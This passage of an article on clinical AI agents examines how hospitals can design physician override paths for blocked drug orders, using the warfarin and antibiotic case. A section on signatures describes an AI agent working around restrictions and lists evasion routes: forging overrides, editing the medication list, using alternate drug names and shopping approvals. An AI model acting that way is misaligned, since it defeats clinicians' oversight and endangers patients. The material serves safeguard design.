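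Insurers' coverage policies are closer to that harder problem. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes them as difficult even for experts to apply accurately to specific situations. Its benchmark has models predict the outcomes of such cases, and it warns that a wrong prediction could lead a patient not to appeal. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) used a program to retrieve the relevant policy text and organise it into explicit facts and rules. This raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed findings, by 4.5% and cut the cost of running the model by 44%. They built the system to support human reviewers, so the results don't show how well a model would decide claims alone.

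Tests on hospital policy are rarer and less encouraging. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-5 often broke a policy given to it only as written instructions. The rules were mostly clear, and newer models may follow them better, but a model that decides alone has to follow clear rules as well as interpret unclear ones.

Even if a later model could interpret policy better than most physicians, that would not give it the authority to decide. Hospitals already separate competence from authority for their staff. A resident may know exactly how to treat a patient's pneumonia and still need a senior physician's signature for certain drugs, and an experienced nurse may spot a wrong dose without having permission to change it. Authority depends on who has to answer for the result and on whether the hospital can withdraw that authority from someone who misuses it.

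Competence is still a good reason to grant authority. A hospital could measure a model's errors on one type of decision, such as small warfarin adjustments after a routine INR test, and let it make those decisions alone if the error rate stays low. Xu and colleagues describe autonomy as a limited permission that the hospital can revoke. People who favour the rival proposal can fairly reply that hospitals may withhold this permission long after the evidence supports granting it, and that the delay harms patients.

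Until that evidence exists, a hospital can let the model escalate cases that no rule has stopped, but not release orders that a rule has blocked. For example, the model may escalate a case if it finds a recent stomach bleed in the notes. If the model misreads the policy, the usual result is then an unnecessary review, and the hospital still benefits from the model's ability to interpret information that the rules don't cover.

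### An agent that leaves all individual advice to a physician

Google tested a much more cautious arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Its agent, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both later, edits them if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

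The study used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had little experience of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write up the case. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the write-ups without being told who had done the interview, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

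| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues stress that the comparison with human clinicians is not a fair test of the clinicians' ability, because the task was unfamiliar and doctors learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take a history. The agent asked about only 64% of the red-flag symptoms listed for each case, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. An escalation rule for red flags can't be triggered by a symptom that nobody has asked about,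 although a good clinician wouldn't ask about every symptom on the list.

More surprisingly, the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of cases and reduced it in about 22%. For the human groups, edits tended to help. On this measure, $q$ was no lower than $p$ for the agent, and the review took time without preventing errors. However, the edits improved the agent's follow-up recommendations, and reviewers consistently corrected details it had made up.

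The poor effect on diagnosis has other possible explanations. The agent's diagnoses were already rated highly, so chance alone would make some look worse the second time. The reviewers had no training in the task, and the raters may have disagreed with them about what a good note contains. An average over 60 invented cases is also a poor measure of how well review catches rare, dangerous errors, which is its main purpose. Still, a hospital can't assume that sending a case to a physician will improve it.

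The system depends on recognising "individual medical advice", which is the kind of vague term that rules handle badly. Vedadi and colleagues define it as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle, that is tailored to the patient. A second agent checks every reply against this definition before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts.

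To test the checker, the researchers had three medical students rate 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations on a five-point scale, from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. The three agreed 80% of the time. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most often and used the result as the correct answer. The checker, with 11 labelled examples in its instructions, matched this answer 96% of the time.

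That figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is, because the researchers developed its instructions on the same conversations and removed some of the difficult cases when they dropped the student who disagreed most. Even at a 4% error rate, with about 13 labelled turns per conversation, roughly four conversations in ten would contain at least one misjudged turn if the errors were independent. Some of those errors would let advice through, and others would only make the agent too cautious.

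In the main study, raters found that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice in none of its interviews, compared with 15% for the physicians and 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Some interviews were hard to classify. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could count as a recommendation tailored to the patient or as part of taking a history.

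Several reviewers also found that the decision screen gave them too few options. They could send the message or request a follow-up consultation, but they wanted to phone the patient themselves, order tests or send someone directly to emergency care.

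## How an override path is built

The physician on duty now has the blocked antibiotic order and needs a way to release it if that is the right decision. An override path is the set of screens, permissions and checks that lets the physician release the order. It begins with the block and ends when the override expires.

### Who can pass the block

A hospital first has to decide which blocks a clinician may override at all. Zheng and colleagues sort the constraints on a clinical agent into six classes:

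| Class | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline rules | Near-deterministic indications and contraindications | No cetuximab for a tumour with an activating KRAS mutation |
| Coding | Whether each term has the right standard code | A lab measurement must not carry the code for a diagnosis |
| Provenance | Whether someone can trace a claim to its source | A recommendation cites the record and the guideline section behind it |
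| Patient-specific rules | Conflicts between a proposal and the patient's history | No drug with a major interaction for a patient on warfarin |
| Governance | Privacy law and data-sharing agreements | An agent may not combine two hospitals' data without permission |
| Uncertainty | Questions that need judgement | An oncologist departs from a guideline when no standard treatment is left |

They then separate two events that can look the same in a patient's chart. A justified override is a clinician's departure from a soft norm, with a recorded reason and a responsible signer. An agent failure is a violation of a hard constraint that the software should have blocked, or an override that lacks an authorised signer and a reason. A hospital needs this distinction because a chart that shows warfarin and the antibiotic together doesn't reveal whether a physician weighed the risk or the software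 failed to block the order.

Zheng and colleagues treat the warfarin rule as a hard constraint, so even a physician's careful, signed override of it would count as an agent failure, in the same category as a miscoded lab result.

Other parts of the design, which nobody has built yet, could allow a better answer. A violated constraint can either end the agent's plan or trigger a clinician override, and the same check can be mandatory in intensive care but advisory at an outpatient visit. A hospital could also make a rule hard or soft depending on who is acting. The agent could then never override the warfarin rule, but a physician could, and neither could override the rule against injecting vincristine into the spinal fluid.

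A poor decision can also count as a "justified" override. A physician could release the antibiotic for a patient who had a stomach bleed last week, and the override would meet the definition if the physician signed it and gave "benefit outweighs risk" as the reason. The definition is useful because it makes someone accountable for the decision, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the decision was sound.

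### What the physician sees

The randomised trial in Philadelphia tested an override path for warfarin and the antibiotic. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the message that clinicians saw when they ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other. It called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first.

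Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that they were giving the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia. They entered this reason for only seven alerts. The exception did not cover treatment, so a physician treating the pneumonia would have had to phone.

The trial randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to either this block or the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the block group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the comparison group would have received an alert. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the block as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is a statistically adjusted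 reduction in the odds. The reorder rate itself was about half as high with the block, at 43% compared with 86.5%. The block worked best in the first three months, then steadily became less effective.

The four treatment delays that ended the trial were as follows:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as prevention.
- One patient waited a day for warfarin.
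- Another waited three days for warfarin.

If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert, about one in 13 of those patients had a delay. The alert's wording may have contributed to the two warfarin delays, since it made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin.

The outcome measure was also flawed, because it counted a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success, as long as the ten minutes passed without a new order. The trial did not compare bleeding between the groups, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The university's review board had at first doubted whether withholding the block from the comparison group was ethical, because its members were so sure the block would help. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists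 phone, according to Penn Medicine.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes reported better outcomes too. But it singles out the Philadelphia trial and an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose. In both cases, the alert changed what doctors ordered, as intended, but some patients were worse off.

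A better screen for the blocked antibiotic would show the prohibition along with the information the physician needs: the latest INR and its date, the warfarin dose and the reason for it, the evidence for pneumonia, any recent bleeding, and the other drugs that could treat the infection. The software should take these facts straight from the record, because an agent that has missed a stomach bleed will also leave it out of its summary, and a physician who reads only the summary will miss it too.

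### The choices and the reason

The physician should be able to cancel the order, change it, override the block or ask a colleague. Each choice needs some care in its design:

| Choice | In the warfarin case | What the software should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel | The physician decides against the antibiotic | Keep the case open until the pneumonia has another treatment |
| Change | The physician picks a second-choice drug | Run every check again on the new order |
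| Override | The physician gives the antibiotic with warfarin | Ask for a reason, a monitoring plan and a signature |
| Ask a colleague | The physician calls a pharmacist about the warfarin dose | Keep the order on hold and the clock running |

Clinicians sometimes want to postpone a decision, and a screen without that option records the delay as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Primary care doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most commonly because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Few of these reasons are disagreements with the advice. A few weeks' delay is often harmless for the blood pressure drug, but a physician who defers the pneumonia decision should have to say until when.

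That study also shows why the signature should be a separate step. The alert came with a drug order already ticked, and doctors who accepted it signed only about a third of the time. The study suggests that most of them changed their minds before signing. Some may have forgotten, which would be a fault in the path. Either way, if accepting the ticked order had been enough, many patients would have received a drug their doctor never signed for.

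The reason field needs a list of common reasons plus an "other" option with a text box. A list is quick to use and easy to count, but it can leave out the reason that applies, and nobody can list every good exception to the warfarin rule in advance. If the Philadelphia alert had offered only its prevention exception, a physician treating the pneumonia would have had to pick a false reason or give up.

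The physician should also have to order any follow-up mentioned in the reason, because typing "will monitor INR" in a text box doesn't order a test. The software can require the physician to release the antibiotic order together with the lower warfarin dose and the first INR test. The agent can draft all three orders, but it should not write the reason, because a physician who signs a ready-made paragraph may not have thought about the risk at all.

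### The signature, and keeping the agent away from it

If an agent could grant its own override, the warfarin rule would be only advisory. The agent might override the rule without bad intent, because it treats the block as an obstacle to finishing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where the company's model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

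Instructions to the model are therefore not enough, and the hospital has to make a forged override technically impossible, or close to it. The usual means is separate credentials. A credential is whatever proves an identity to a computer, such as a password, a badge or a secret key. A secure path could work like this:

1. The agent submits the antibiotic order under its own account, which has permission to propose orders but not to override rules.
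2. The rule engine blocks the order and computes a fingerprint from its contents. Any change to the drug, dose or patient gives a different fingerprint.
3. The physician opens the override screen, which runs outside the agent's session, and proves their identity again with a badge and a PIN.
4. A signing service records the rule, the fingerprint, the physician, the reason and the expiry time. It signs this record with a secret key that the agent can't reach.
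5. The rule engine verifies the signature and evaluates the order again.

In Cedar, the rule language used earlier for the warfarin rule, the exception could look like this:

```
unless {
  context has override &&
  context.override.rule == "no_tmp_smx_with_warfarin" &&
  context.override.order == context.order_fingerprint &&
  context.override.signer_role == "physician" &&
  context.override.expired == false
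}
```

This code replaces the exception for confirmed pneumonia. It checks that an authorised person has made the clinical judgement about this order and that the override is still in force. A program can evaluate both conditions reliably without having to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

The engine must accept the code's input values only from the signing service, because an agent that could fill in `signer_role` itself could bypass the check. A chat message can't serve as a signature, since the agent could misreport the conversation or ask a question so loosely that "yes, go ahead" seems to cover the interaction. If the agent works inside the physician's own login, the engine can't distinguish the agent's approval from the physician's, so step 3 requires a second proof of identity.

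Even with a perfect signature, an agent might get past the rule. It could mark warfarin as discontinued, order the antibiotic while the rule detects no conflict, and then restart the warfarin. It could order the antibiotic as co-trimoxazole if the rule lists only the drug's other name. Or it could send the same request to one physician after another until one signs. The hospital can close these gaps by requiring approval for changes to the medication list, matching drugs by their ingredients, and showing each physician any earlier refusals.

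Zheng and colleagues let the software that plans an agent's work narrow the agent's access but never widen it. Applied to overrides, this principle means a physician's signature releases one order and gives the agent no new powers.

### Scope, and a death at a dispensing cabinet

An override can apply to one order, to one patient or to a whole rule. Choosing the wrong scope is dangerous, as automated dispensing cabinets, the computer-controlled drug cupboards on hospital wards, show most clearly. Normally a nurse picks from a list of drugs that a pharmacist has checked for that patient. In an emergency, the nurse can use an override to take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed it.

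In December 2017, a patient at an American hospital needed a sedative before a scan because she was claustrophobic. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* (2019) reconstructs what happened from a federal report. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam. A nurse typed "VE" at the medication cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet was searching by generic name. The nurse switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

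The screen displayed a warning in a red box that the drug should go with an urgent order, and then the cabinet opened. The nurse read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, gave the injection and left. About half an hour later, a transporter found the patient unresponsive, and the patient died the next day.

The nurse didn't need the override to get the sedative. Extracts from the federal report reposted by ZDoggMD, a physician's commentary site, show that the pharmacy had verified the order at 2:49 p.m., ten minutes before the nurse took out the vecuronium. The nurse used the override to get around a problem searching for the drug. KFF Health News reported that an investigator's testimony at the nurse's trial appeared to support the defence's argument that failures in the hospital's systems had made the error possible.

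Several safeguards failed that day, but the override made the mix-up possible at the cabinet because it opened a list of drugs unrelated to the doctor's order. An override tied to the sedative order could have released only the sedative.

The Institute recommends limiting cabinet overrides to a handful of drugs and to emergencies in which waiting for a pharmacist would seriously harm the patient. Before releasing a paralysing drug, the cabinet should prompt the nurse to give its purpose, without offering "other" as an answer, and to verify that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. Leaving out "other" makes sense here, unlike for the antibiotic, because a paralysing drug has very few legitimate uses.

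For the antibiotic, the narrowest override covers a single order. The physician's signature suspends the interaction rule for that order, while the allergy check and the maximum dose still apply. But the block returns whenever the order changes, for example when the patient improves and switches from intravenous doses to tablets. In the Philadelphia trial, the block fired 194 times for 52 patients, an average of nearly four times each, although the published figures don't show how many were repeats for a decision already made.

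Applying the override to everything ordered for the patient would avoid repeated requests, but it can be too broad. If the same patient got a bladder infection six months later, the override would still allow the antibiotic, even though a safer drug would work as well. A sensible compromise is to limit the override to this patient, this drug and this episode of pneumonia, within a dose range the physician sets. The Cedar code would then check each order against those limits instead of against the fingerprint of a single order.

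Switching the rule off for everybody is a policy change, so that option should not appear on the physician's screen. A physician who thinks the rule is wrong needs a way to report it to the committee that owns it.

### Expiry and INR monitoring

The override is safe only if somebody watches the patient's INR, so its expiry should follow the treatment. A fixed limit of a few hours, like the 12-hour exception for remote clinics in Mavračić's Policy Cards, would run out long before the 21-day course ended. Here is how the course might go, with doses and results made up for illustration:

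| Day | What happens | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The INR is 2.4. The physician overrides the block and lowers warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg a day | Releases the antibiotic, the new warfarin dose and the INR test orders together |
| 3 | The INR is 3.4, above the target range | Sends the result to the physician, who lowers the dose again |
| 6 to 20 | The INR settles between 2 and 3 | Contacts the physician if a test is overdue |
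| 21 | The antibiotic course ends and the override expires | Asks the physician to review the warfarin dose |
| 25 onwards | The INR starts to fall | Keeps the tests going until the INR is stable |

The last two rows are easy to forget. Once the antibiotic is gone, the liver breaks down warfarin at its normal speed again, and the reduced dose may be too low to prevent a clot. If monitoring stopped with the antibiotic, the path would protect the patient from bleeding but then leave them at risk of a stroke.

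A very high result should reach the physician urgently at any point during treatment. Ways to lower it include reducing or pausing the warfarin and giving vitamin K. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* adds blood products, such as plasma and clotting-factor concentrates, as rescue options for major bleeding.

But a missed test or an expired override must never stop the antibiotic automatically. If the physician entered 14 days by mistake and the software cancelled the remaining doses on day 14, a clerical error would interrupt treatment for a dangerous infection. Expiry should instead block new orders under the override and prompt a clinician to renew it or end the treatment.

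Facts can also go out of date before the override is signed. Xu and colleagues want the control software to specify how long each result stays valid. For this order, an INR from yesterday may be recent enough, but the physician should repeat one from three weeks ago. The first dose of the antibiotic does not have to wait for the new result.

### If nobody answers

The on-duty physician may be in the middle of a resuscitation when the blocked order arrives, and be unable to respond. Xu and colleagues also call for every guardrail to have a named owner and for the software to handle timeouts through a fallback agreed in advance. It would be unsafe to approve the order by default, because dangerous orders would go through whenever the ward was busy, or to cancel it by default, because the patient would go without treatment and nobody would know.

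Some machines can fall back to a safe state. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, an October 2026 paper on pumps that adjust blood pressure drugs by themselves, suggests that a malfunctioning system could revert to a fixed infusion rate within set limits while sounding loud alarms. This works because the patient is already on the drug and can probably tolerate the recent rate for a few minutes. The patient with pneumonia has no treatment to continue, so the system has to fall back on another person.

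The same paper notes that today's pump alarms require a clinician to be nearby, since the pumps don't routinely contact anyone remotely. An override request needs to reach clinicians who are elsewhere. It might go to the on-duty physician first, to a second physician after 15 minutes, and to the senior physician and the pharmacist by phone after 30. Opening and closing the screen should not stop this escalation. Two of the delays in Philadelphia lasted three days, and might have been shorter if somebody had checked a list of unresolved blocks every few hours.

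The physician also needs a route that doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent or the signing service is down, the physician must still be able to order the antibiotic by phone or on paper, as clinicians already do when hospital record systems fail.

### How much friction is worth it

Every extra step makes careless overrides less likely but also slows good ones. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, are an example of a device with warnings that are very easy to pass. Their settings have soft and hard limits, which work like the soft and hard stops on an ordering screen.

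*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions. Nurses and other users overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of the alerts about large changes in rate. Most of these overrides may well have been right, because staff often raise a dose deliberately as they watch its effect, but the data don't show which ones were.

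Typing a reason for each override, at 20 seconds apiece, would have taken staff at an average hospital in the sample roughly half an hour a day in total, spread over about a hundred interruptions. In the Philadelphia trial, the clinicians with the block saw only about one alert a day between them, so a two-minute form would have been a small burden. A hospital can therefore require much more effort to override a rare, serious block than a common one.

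Hard limits look much better in the pump data, where they produced 68% of the "good catches", or alerts that led staff to reprogram the pump. But Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a catch without knowing whether the original setting was a mistake. Users can also escape a hard limit by leaving the drug library, the list of drugs and limits that the pump checks against. About 4% of all infusions ran outside the library, although the study doesn't show how many of those followed a hard stop. Leaving the library is worse than an override because it turns off every dose check. A physician who can't override the warfarin rule may be tempted to do something similar, such as removing warfarin from the medication list.

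There is better evidence that hard limits can restrain extreme doses. A health system with several sites added them to its pumps for vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. When staff went past a soft limit, they exceeded it by an average of 188% before the change and 95% after. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop, but setting a hard limit far above the soft one seems a good design, because it leaves room for judgement and still catches a misplaced decimal point.

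Hospitals use a different balance for emergency access to records, known as "break-glass" access. A clinician who has no assigned role in a patient's care can open the record after passing a warning and giving a reason. The access usually ends after a set time, and the hospital can review afterwards whether it was justified. A low barrier makes sense because a delay could kill the patient, while an improper look at the record violates privacy but rarely causes physical injury. The prospect of a review deters most snooping, but it is a weaker safeguard for drug orders because a later review can't undo harm such as a fatal bleed. If an agent is running when a physician uses break-glass access, only the physician should get the access, because the agent could otherwise copy from a record it has no permission to read.

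Each kind of friction has its own price:

| Step | What it costs | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation button | About a second | Catches a slip, until pressing it becomes a habit |
| Reason from a list | A few seconds, and false answers if the right one is missing | Reasons that the hospital can count |
| Typed reason | Half a minute or more | An explanation that a colleague can question |
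| Phone call to a pharmacist | Several minutes, or much longer at night | Advice on the dose and the alternatives |
| Second signature | A wait for another qualified person | An independent check, if that person reads the chart |
| Enforced delay | Time without treatment | Time for a test result or second thoughts |

An enforced delay is reasonable when the patient loses little by waiting, as with a proposal to stop a long-term drug that is causing no harm. Such a delay is plainly wrong for severe pneumonia. For certain drugs, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that a second practitioner at the cabinet verify the patient, drug, strength, route and purpose. With vecuronium, this check easily justifies the delay except in the most urgent cases, because a single wrong dose can kill within minutes.

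The antibiotic allows a less demanding arrangement because the risks of withholding it and giving it develop at different speeds. Untreated pneumonia can worsen within hours, while the effect on the INR builds up over several days, so the first dose adds very little bleeding risk. One physician can therefore sign to release the first dose immediately, and a pharmacist can review the warfarin plan before the next day's doses.

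## How well clinicians use the power to override

A signature can prove which physician released the antibiotic, but not whether that physician weighed the risk. Most of the evidence on how well clinicians make such decisions comes from ordinary drug alerts, where a person chooses a drug and software warns against it. Researchers gathered much of this evidence between 2009 and 2021, before medical AI agents reached clinics. But there is far more of it than evidence on AI advice, and it concerns rules very similar to the one about warfarin.

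### Overrides of drug alerts

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found that physicians overrode 90% of interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Hospitals differ so much that neither average is a good guide to any one of them.

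A 90% override rate would be fine if 90% of the alerts were wrong. To check, researchers have pharmacists or physicians read patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* compared 23 such studies, in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%.

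Much of that spread comes from the type of alert. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers there approved of about 60% of the overrides they examined. They approved of 98% when the alert concerned a duplicate drug, but only 2.2% when it suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys. The choice of clinicians also affects the results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* rated 68.2% of 496 overrides in primary care as appropriate, but all 496 came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

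Some of the best evidence on harm comes from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode 88.5% of medication alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists checked 2,448 of those overrides against criteria set in advance and judged 81.6% appropriate. Reviewers who didn't know the pharmacists' verdicts then found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

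Those rates imply that roughly three quarters of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because these were much more common than inappropriate ones. A clinician who overrides an alert for a good reason still exposes the patient to the risk.

Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 injuries as only possibly due to the drug. The most common was a prolonged QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. One patient whose QT interval was already long had a cardiac arrest after a clinician overrode an alert about adding trazodone, and died a few days later. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), an earlier study, drew on more than 47,000 overridden intensive care alerts and identified seven adverse drug events.

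Serious harm after an override seems to be uncommon, at least in intensive care, where staff watch patients closely. It is less clear whether the alerts themselves make patients safer. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected measured clinical outcomes, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

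Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for mistaken overrides, but it is hard to measure. Ray and Wilson (2026) examined systematic reviews of alert fatigue and found that its criteria were poorly defined. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts also felt less vigilant, though busy shifts could have caused both. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert made an override more likely. But many of the repeat alerts were probably for refills of a painkiller the patient already tolerated, so dismissing them may have been sensible.

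### A thousand blocks

A high share of appropriate overrides can hide a serious problem. Suppose a hospital's rules block 1,000 orders, and 100 of the blocks are warranted, meaning the patient is better off without the order. Clinicians override 900 of the blocks, including 40 of the warranted ones. About 96% of the overrides are appropriate, but clinicians have still overridden 40% of the warranted blocks.

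| | Overridden | Followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranted blocks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unwarranted blocks | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 overrides, 860 (96%) were appropriate. The other 40 removed the block for 40 of the 100 patients who needed it. Another 40 patients went without a drug they should have had because nobody overrode the block. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would probably be pleased with the 96% rate, but it would miss this last group completely.

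If clinicians instead overrode 900 blocks at random, without reading them, they would override about 90 of the warranted blocks and 810 of the others, so 90% of their overrides would still be appropriate. The loss of protection would more than double, from 40% to 90%, but the appropriate share would fall by only six points because it depends mostly on how few blocks were warranted.

Measuring lost protection requires reviewing the blocks that clinicians followed as well as those they overrode. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports such a review of 200 overridden alerts and 182 others. Of the 382 alerts, 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts clinicians often override, so the share across all alerts may be higher, and one warranted block in ten is plausible.

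Even when clinicians override relatively few alerts, most of those overrides may be inappropriate. In one outpatient system that raised alerts on 2.7% of prescriptions, physicians overrode 38.7% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 2.2% of those overrides appropriate.

The table also weights all warranted blocks equally, although one may prevent a fatal bleed and another an upset stomach. A hospital should weight the missed ones by the harm involved, as in the cost test for escalation.

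The pneumonia patient shows one more weakness in these counts. A physician who dismisses every interaction alert would release the antibiotic, which is the right drug, and a chart reviewer could well call the override appropriate, even though the physician might never have lowered the warfarin dose. In the Boston units, clinicians gave a reason for only 27.9% of the interaction overrides that the pharmacists reviewed. About two thirds of those reasons were "will monitor", which does not establish that anyone then monitored the patient.

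### When the advice comes from an AI

Physicians may also trust an agent's order too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

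| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, and no hospital would keep a product with that error rate. But people who meet an error only once in 200 cases might be even less likely to look for it.

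Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

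| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the second group got good advice on the other three. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

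The trial compared good AI advice with bad and had no group without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without it. The 14 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions, which misled some physicians, with the loss of correct suggestions that would have helped the second group.

A Spanish experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

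The second number shows how often doctors and software make the same mistake independently, so a study that counted every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would greatly overstate the problem. The remaining gap of 17 points is large, but with so few doctors it could be chance ($P = 0.09$). Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

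Evidence from real care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no signs of copying. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could miss a few physicians who followed the chatbot into a few bad errors, because those errors would hardly change the notes as a whole.

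Hospitals should worry most about rubber-stamping, or signing without really reading, when agents draft dozens of orders a day. Researchers have instead measured how long clinicians take with AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it 565. That difference could be due to chance. In the Spanish experiment, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. These times don't show how carefully anyone read, since a physician may need only ten seconds to approve a routine INR test properly, and a tired one may look at a warfarin order for two minutes without taking it in.

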